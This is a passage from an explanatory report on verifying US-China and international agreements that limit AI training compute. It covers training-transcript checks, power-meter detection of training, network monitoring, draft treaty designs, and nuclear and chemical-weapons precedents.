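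A hash does not show what the model was, so the developer would also have to keep a training transcript containing the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and saved versions of the model from different points in the run. The developer would have to produce a transcript of the training that led to each snapshot inspectors found.

Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would cost as much as the original training. The verifier would instead choose a few pairs of neighbouring saved versions, start from the earlier one and repeat only the training in between. The transcript passes if

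distance between the recorded and repeated parameters < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for the random differences that chips introduce even when they repeat the same work. Once the verifier accepts a transcript, it can read off how much compute the run used, what kind of data went in and what the model can do.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how large a run the verifier wants to catch. Take a company with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, 315 of those chips could reach the limit in a year. Shavit's chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, so the chance that a chip has saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e^−3, or 95 percent. A randomly chosen chip then has a

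0.00315 × 0.95 = 0.3 percent

chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching it. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they would need about 24,300, or nearly a quarter of the company's chips.

This strictly applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit look the same as those from a lawful run that stopped in time.

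#### Keeping the model secret

Few developers would hand a rival government their data and models. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later load the transcript itself into the cluster. Software there would confirm that the transcript matched the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and check that the run followed the rules. The verifier would learn whether the run passed but would not see the data.

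#### Problems that Shavit left open

The scheme works only if false transcripts are very hard to make. Researchers had already shown in 2023 that they could fool an earlier method of this kind, and Shavit left finding a provably secure method to future work. Developers could make fraud harder by filing a hash of their settings and data before training begins, when they cannot know what the snapshots will contain. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until the model produces it.

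AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no simple way to tell from a chip's memory whether it had been training a model. Until someone finds a way, he would exempt some chips from monitoring, but a state could then use those chips for forbidden work.

As of late 2026, nobody appeared to have built the whole system. Monitoring firmware that a verifier can trust, which the scheme needs, does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

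### What a power meter can reveal

Operators control the chips and their software, so several researchers have turned to equipment that the verifier could own. A meter on a power cable does not rely on data from the chip, and training has a recognisable pattern of electricity use.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, then trained software to tell apart training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use drops briefly when it updates the model's parameters. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent.

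Software of this kind has to be trained on examples of forbidden work, so it may miss work disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work that the operator had declared, on another H200, and had the monitor flag anything that looked different.

Neither method would be easy to apply to a data centre with 100,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore looks at using a single power meter for a whole site. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The researchers' software follows this rhythm even when the timing drifts. They tested it only on simulated power data.

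| Test | Setting | Undisguised training detected | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97 percent accuracy across all three kinds of work | At least 99 percent for three disguises, 48–88 percent for the hardest |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9 percent of five-second recordings | At least 99.9 percent of five-second recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96 percent of five-minute periods | At least 87 percent of runs watched for a day |

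An extra rule raised Gargiulo and Kulp's result for the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. They compare this with an earlier study whose detector used the chip's own readings of power, temperature and similar quantities. That detector was 98 percent accurate on average but caught only 43 percent of the hardest cases, and an operator could falsify the readings.

In the simulation, only one disguise worked well against the site meter. Small-scale tests suggested that a developer using it would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. A state with plenty of spare chips might accept that increase.

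False alarms matter as much as detection. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor with that error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but a method that works on one chip may produce too many false alarms on a cluster. The simulated site meter had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per day-long observation, so a verifier watching 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day.

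The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a state is honest either. Kimpson's method depends on clean recordings of the declared work. With one flawed set of recordings, it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms on lawful work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a fault. He recommends that verifiers watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

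His model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters. His test operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor, though a government trying to cheat presumably would.

#### How much work could be hidden

A verifier who knows that a chip is running declared work still doesn't know how much other work it is doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tries to set an upper limit on this hidden work using the chip's metered energy, since every operation uses energy. But on an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the length of the numbers, and a verifier cannot see this from the meter.

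A meter alone sets only a weak limit on hidden work. Even if the verifier can confirm the declared number format, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in that format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work could use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

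With extra information and restrictions, including repeating the declared work under known conditions, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. If the results for one chip held for a whole site that could perform 10^26 operations during an inspection period, the hidden work that the verifier could not exclude would fall from 1.16 × 10^26 operations to 5.9 × 10^24. Re-running declared work is therefore useful even when the verifier already has a trustworthy meter, but it still requires something like Shavit's trusted cluster because the work is secret.

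### Watching the network

Verifiers could also record the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device is designed for sites that run language models for outside customers.

Such a device would make it harder to move the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the work. Incoming data is also hard to check, because customers can type anything into a chatbot, including hidden information. Extra devices on the connections between chips could capture data from the computation and provide a second check.

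Some clues that work for a cloud company, such as the number of chips one customer uses, are of little use when states check each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates that clue's feasibility as low for a treaty, because the state is in effect the only customer and can divide a large job into many small ones.

### Three designs for an agreement

Since every method has gaps, most proposals combine several. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheating state would have to defeat all six. They conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but only after significant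 research progress.

Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* the same year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The table shows some of the differences, using Koopmanschap and Barten's classification.

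| Measure | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registry of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections at chip factories | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Re-running declared work | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Official approval before training | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on chip production | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
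| Gathering chips in monitored sites | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find all its chip clusters, list them and move them into facilities declared to a treaty body. Inspectors must be able to reach each facility easily, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. The treaty body can also ask countries to use fewer sites. Owners must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

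Gathering the chips would make them much easier to watch, and any large cluster elsewhere would be a violation in itself. But the draft's limits are far below what outsiders can detect. It would require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s in a building that looks like a hospital from above could reach that level in about a month. The ban would therefore depend heavily on production records and informants.

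Baker and colleagues' verification layers suit a less ambitious agreement, in which companies keep their own data centres and the rules cover only projects using thousands of chips. Such an agreement seems more realistic for governments that want to keep building AI, and its gaps would matter less because breaking the rules would take more hardware.

#### Who would hold the register

In the MIRI draft, countries declare their sites to the treaty body, which would in effect hold the master register. Shavit's consortium of governments would also fill this role. Either would work better than having each state hold the only copy of its own list, because a state with the only copy could change old entries without other states noticing.

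A complete register would also show states what computing power their rivals have and where it is. To limit this, states could borrow Shavit's use of hashes. Each state could give the treaty body a hash of every entry and reveal only the entries that inspectors selected. The state could not alter an entry afterwards without changing its hash, and its rivals would not see the full list.

### One site and three countries

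An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent 20,000 chips there to a Chinese developer. A world total would include those chips three times if all three countries declared them, and omit them if each country left the others to declare them.

Malaysia should be accountable for the chips' presence, because only Malaysia can admit inspectors. The United States could require the owner to confirm the inventory and report sales. China is the only one of the three with direct authority over the developer, so it should be accountable for what the developer trained. The register could then count each chip once, by location, and list its owner and user separately. The training compute would count towards China's limit.

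The MIRI draft has a similar rule for chips that cross a border. The sending and receiving countries must both agree on the route, custody and receipt with the treaty body, so that a government is always responsible for the chips.

Verification would be harder if Malaysia had not joined the agreement, because inspectors would have no right to enter the site. The other two governments could require their companies either to accept inspections by contract or to stop using the site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the MIRI draft's measures include restrictions on cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

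### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear inspectors have used material balances for decades. A plant reports how much uranium or plutonium it started with, received, shipped and still has, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks into unexplained differences. Chips are easier to count because each one is a separate object. Nuclear material can be a powder, gas or liquid, and some of it sticks to the pipes, so even an honest plant's figures rarely match exactly.

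Checking how chips were used is harder than checking how uranium was used. An inspector can measure the physical difference between weapons-grade uranium and reactor fuel, but training a forbidden model doesn't change the chip. This is why Shavit wants chips to store snapshots of the model's weights.

Kimpson compares his monitor's alarms to what nuclear inspectors at the IAEA call an anomaly, which starts an investigation but is not a finding of guilt, because an operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its work. He also compares his reference recordings to the templates that researchers have proposed for verifying nuclear warheads, where the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

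The politics are less encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China are recognised nuclear powers and have no general duty to accept them. An AI agreement between them would be more like the START treaties, under which Russia and the United States let each other inspect their missiles because each got the same access in return. But missiles are single-purpose military equipment, while inspectors of AI chips would have to enter private companies' data centres.

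The Chemical Weapons Convention provides more experience with civilian industry. Its members must declare factories that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors visit some of these factories even though nearly all do ordinary work. The convention also covers chemical weapons that a state owns or possesses, as well as those on its territory, a useful precedent for data centres with foreign owners.

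The convention's record is less encouraging on whether declarations are complete. After Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, inspectors spent years finding gaps in the declaration. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none did in at least the convention's first 25 years. All three AI proposals include challenge inspections, which would help only if governments were willing to ask for them.

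### Secrecy, sovereignty and hidden chips

Governments and companies have good reason to fear that inspections would expose their secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used the same kinds of physical signals that reveal training to recover a model's structure and parameters, and even the text that users had typed. A meter that takes infrequent readings for a whole building should reveal less than a probe that takes frequent readings on every chip. A sealed device that reported only whether the work matched its declaration would reveal even less, but both sides would have to trust the device.

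A state might refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Shavit suggests taking selected chips to a neutral site, with any storage removed first. Inspectors could then confirm that the chips exist and read their snapshots, but they would not learn what else is in the building. Shavit also warns, based on the history of arms control, that the strictest possible checks may make states less likely to comply. An agreement might work better if it started with production counts and a few large sites.

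The objection about undeclared chips has no complete answer. Defenders of an agreement can reply that a few hidden chips matter little under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach. That argument is much weaker for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Limits will also have to drop as algorithms improve, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

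They do not examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. China would need to trust that American officials were inspecting Google, and the United States would need to trust that Chinese officials were inspecting Huawei. Joint inspections would help, but each government would still depend on the other to allow them.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

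The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about checking each other's declarations. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement left open which incidents would count and what information each side would share.

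In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. None of these accounts mentions chip declarations, inspections or limits on training.

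Chris McGuire, the former State Department official who criticised the gap in the subsidiary rules, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo points out that even for the incident channel, both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.
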